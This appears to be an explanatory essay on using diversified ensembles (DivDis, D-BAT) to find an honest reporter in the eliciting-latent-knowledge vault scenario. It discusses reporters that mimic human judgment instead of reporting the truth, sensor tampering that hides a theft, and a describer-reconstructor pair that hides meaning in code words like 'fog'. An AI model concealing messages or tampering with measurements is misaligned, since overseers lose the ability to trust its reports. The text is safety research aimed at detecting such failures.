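It is hard to decide what to shuffle between the vault's describer and reconstructor. For the pair that learned to write "fog" for a theft and "clear" for a safe scene, randomly swapping the two words before the reconstructor reads them during training would strip them of information and prevent the code from forming. But swapping "stolen" and "safe" would also remove their ordinary meanings, because English is just another convention under the reconstruction loss. A developer would instead need a changing set of readers that can already read English but haven't learned the pair's code, like the independent reconstructors that exposed the codes in Dingeto's invented world. Readers that keep training with the describer could learn the code, as the groups of Hanabi players did.

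### Several solutions from one training set

When the labels fit more than one solution, a developer can try to prevent shared errors, or try to find several of the solutions and choose between them. Friedl and colleagues show that this kind of ambiguity can affect the goals of any system, not just reporters.

Lee and colleagues' method, DivDis, uses one network with several heads. Every head must fit the labelled data, but on a separate set of unlabelled inputs the heads must give statistically independent answers. The loss is

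total = label losses + λ₁ × mutual information between heads + λ₂ × balance penalties

Mutual information measures how much one head's answers reveal about another's. The balance penalty keeps each head's proportion of "yes" answers near an expected value, so that a head can't differ from the others by giving every input the same answer.

D-BAT, from Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, trains separate networks one after another. It trains an ordinary network on the labels, then trains a rival to fit the same labels while contradicting the ordinary network on unlabelled inputs. If the two networks give "stolen" probabilities of p and q, the penalty for agreement on a scene is

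−log( p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q )

The expression inside the logarithm is the probability that the two networks would give different answers if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities.

The two penalties favour different rivals. Suppose two reporters each call 10 of 20 unlabelled scenes "stolen" and are 90% confident every time:

| Rival's answers | Scenes on which they differ | DivDis penalty | D-BAT penalty per scene |
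|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 0 | 0.22 | 1.71 |
| Opposite | 20 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Independent | 10 | 0 | 0.96 |

Lee and colleagues train heads to give independent answers rather than opposite ones, because a head that reverses another's answers still relies on the same features. Pagliardini and colleagues accept opposite answers because their second network also has to fit the training labels. They prove that this works in a simple case where two cues, such as colour and shape, predict the training labels equally well. If the ordinary network uses only colour, the best second network uses only shape. The proof depends on unlabelled data in which the cues occur in new combinations.

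### Results on misleading cues

Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on photographs in which every waterbird in the training set appeared over water and every landbird over land. A network could therefore fit all the labels using only the background. The unlabelled photographs also included birds on the wrong background. After training two heads, the researchers labelled the 16 unlabelled photographs on which the heads differed most and kept the more accurate head. It was 82.4% accurate on the hardest combination of bird and background. An ordinary pair of networks reached 34.8%, and using extra labels to choose between the two raised this only to 36.0%, since labels can't select a network that recognises birds if both rely on the background.

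In tests like this one, DivDis with 4 labels did better than two fine-tuning methods with 128. It did less well on CelebA, a dataset of faces, where its accuracy on the hardest group was 55.0% whether or not researchers could tune it using labels for the misleading cue. A competing method reached 81.1% with that tuning but only 40.6% without it.

D-BAT's results were also strongest where a single cue was completely misleading. It raised accuracy from 12.3% to 90.2% on handwritten digits whose colour matched their label in training but was random in testing. In another test, each training image combined a digit with a photograph of a vehicle. Either one predicted the label in training, but only the vehicle did in testing. Ordinary training scored 50.0%, which is chance, and D-BAT scored 73.3%. D-BAT's score fell to 58.0% when the unlabelled photographs showed frogs, cats and other things instead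 of vehicles.

Pagliardini and colleagues warn that badly chosen unlabelled data can introduce a new shortcut. Suppose all the unlabelled vault footage carries a different timestamp from the labelled footage. A rival could give the same answers as the ordinary reporter on footage with the old timestamp and the opposite answers on footage with the new one. It would fit every label and disagree as required without learning anything about thefts.

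Labeling the examples on which two heads disagree can reveal errors that would be missed by labeling those on which a single network is uncertain. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) argues that a network that has learned a misleading cue can be confidently wrong on exactly the examples that would reveal the problem. Two heads that rely on different cues disagree on those examples, even when both are confident.

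Later work has had mixed results. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) retested both methods and found that their performance depended heavily on the network's design and earlier training. *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (2024) adapts the approach to work without a separate unlabelled set. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Yunis, 2026) found that ensembles penalised for having similar internal representations substantially outperformed ordinary ensembles on images. On language models, no version of this penalty did better than training from different random starts, and three other ways of encouraging diversity made no significant difference. The language-model results are discouraging for reporters, which have to answer in language.

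### Twenty scenes that look alike

Suppose 20 new scenes all show a diamond on its pedestal, and a thief has tampered with the camera in 10 of them. Even if the developer knows that there are 10, the number of ways to call exactly 10 scenes "stolen" is

20! / (10! × 10!) = 184,756

Only one of these splits is true, and requiring reporters to disagree doesn't identify it. Each split, true or false, has no mutual information with 252² = 63,504 others, the ones that share exactly five of its "stolen" scenes. Two false reporters can therefore satisfy the DivDis penalty perfectly.

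D-BAT could even favour the wrong rival. If the ordinary reporter is a human simulator, it labels all 20 scenes "safe". An honest rival disagrees with it on 10 of them, while a rival that labels every scene "stolen" disagrees on all 20. At 90% confidence, the average penalty is 0.96 for the honest rival and 0.20 for the one that always answers "stolen".

Extra labels don't help much while all the splits remain possible. Each yes-or-no label can at best halve the number of candidates, so to guarantee finding the true split, at least 18 of the 20 scenes would need labels. DivDis needs so few labels because training has already reduced the choice to two heads.

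The method therefore depends on which splits are easy for the network to learn. Most of the 184,756 splits follow no pattern, so a network would have to memorise them. A few follow features that the detector already computes, such as the time of day or the diamond's location. Pagliardini and colleagues describe D-BAT as a search among the few simplest solutions, which they assume may include the best one. If the detector records the diamond's location in an accessible form, the honest reporter may be one of those few. If honest translation is as complicated as ARC fears, the search will reach many other solutions first.

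The data also have to distinguish between the solutions. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) studies training data from several environments (here, these could be vaults). If the misleading cue relates to the truth in the same way in every environment, even unlimited data may not identify the right features. If the relation varies enough, the right features can be recovered, and in one setting the number of examples needed is proportional to 1/γ², where γ measures the variation. Doubling γ then cuts that number to a quarter, so a few very different vaults could be more useful than many similar ones.

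Finally, somebody has to recognise the right reporter. People can recognise a waterbird even when it is standing in a forest, but for the 20 vault scenes, labels based on the footage would select the human simulator. Lee and colleagues also chose between heads without new labels, by mapping which part of an image each head relied on, but they already knew which part should matter. Staged tampering would help only with tricks the developer knows.

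*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) recommends testing methods for controlling generalization on cases where a system has interfered with its sensors. Such cases would be much closer to the vault problem than images of birds on the wrong background. The PCA ensembles that resisted the political cue in Canavan and colleagues' experiment are some evidence for using many probes, but the experiment pooled the probes' outputs and didn't require identifying the one honest probe.

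### Hiding parts of the detector

Some entrants in ARC's contest proposed making reporters differ by giving each one a random subset of the detector's activations. They hoped some subsets would contain enough information for an honest reporter but not for a human simulator. A large collection of reporters would then include some honest ones.

The Alignment Research Center objected that a human simulator might need far fewer activations than an honest reporter. Suppose an honest reporter needs 1,000 activations, a simulator needs 10 others, and each subset keeps any given activation with a probability of 99.9%. Then 37% of subsets keep all 1,000, but 99% of those also keep the simulator's 10. Only about one subset in 270 allows honesty and prevents simulation, and no other rate of keeping activations does better. If the detector stores the footage in three separate places, any of which is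 enough for the simulator, the figure falls to about one in 2.8 million.

Hiding activations in correlated groups might make success more likely, but ARC considers it vulnerable to the same counterexample. Training would also have to produce an honest reporter from each suitable subset, and the developer would still have to identify that reporter.

Other entrants wanted the reporter to differ from a known model of human behaviour. A developer could penalise a reporter if its activations help another network predict people, or if a small change would make it a good predictor of people. ARC's counterexample is a reporter that simulates people but scrambles its internal workings so that they are hard to adapt. If simulation is much simpler than honest translation, it may still be simpler with the scrambling added.

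### When a correct component has to disagree

Training components to disagree can make a correct one wrong. If an honest reporter is right about every new scene, a second reporter that always contradicts it is always wrong. Training both together can also make the honest reporter less accurate, because changing either one's answers can reduce the penalty for agreement.

Requiring independent answers is much stricter than requiring independent errors. The earlier pair with independent errors still agreed on 82% of scenes. Two DivDis heads that each label half the scenes "stolen" and give independent answers agree on only 50%. At least one head is wrong wherever they disagree, so their average accuracy can't exceed 75%. If one head is always right, the other is right half the time. A developer can accept this when choosing between the heads, but agreement between them would be weak evidence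 that their answer is correct.

Making components disagree only on unfamiliar inputs can have little effect on their performance on familiar ones. In one of Pagliardini and colleagues' experiments, ensembles of four networks scored 91.2% on familiar kinds of image with D-BAT and 92% without it. In return, the D-BAT ensembles were much less confident about unfamiliar images, with most of their predicted probabilities below 0.7.

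Suppose the vault's owner rejects every plan that any reporter calls "stolen". With an honest reporter and an independent rival, the owner would reject all 10 tampered scenes and 5 of the 10 safe ones. With the rival that calls everything "stolen", the owner would reject all 20 scenes.
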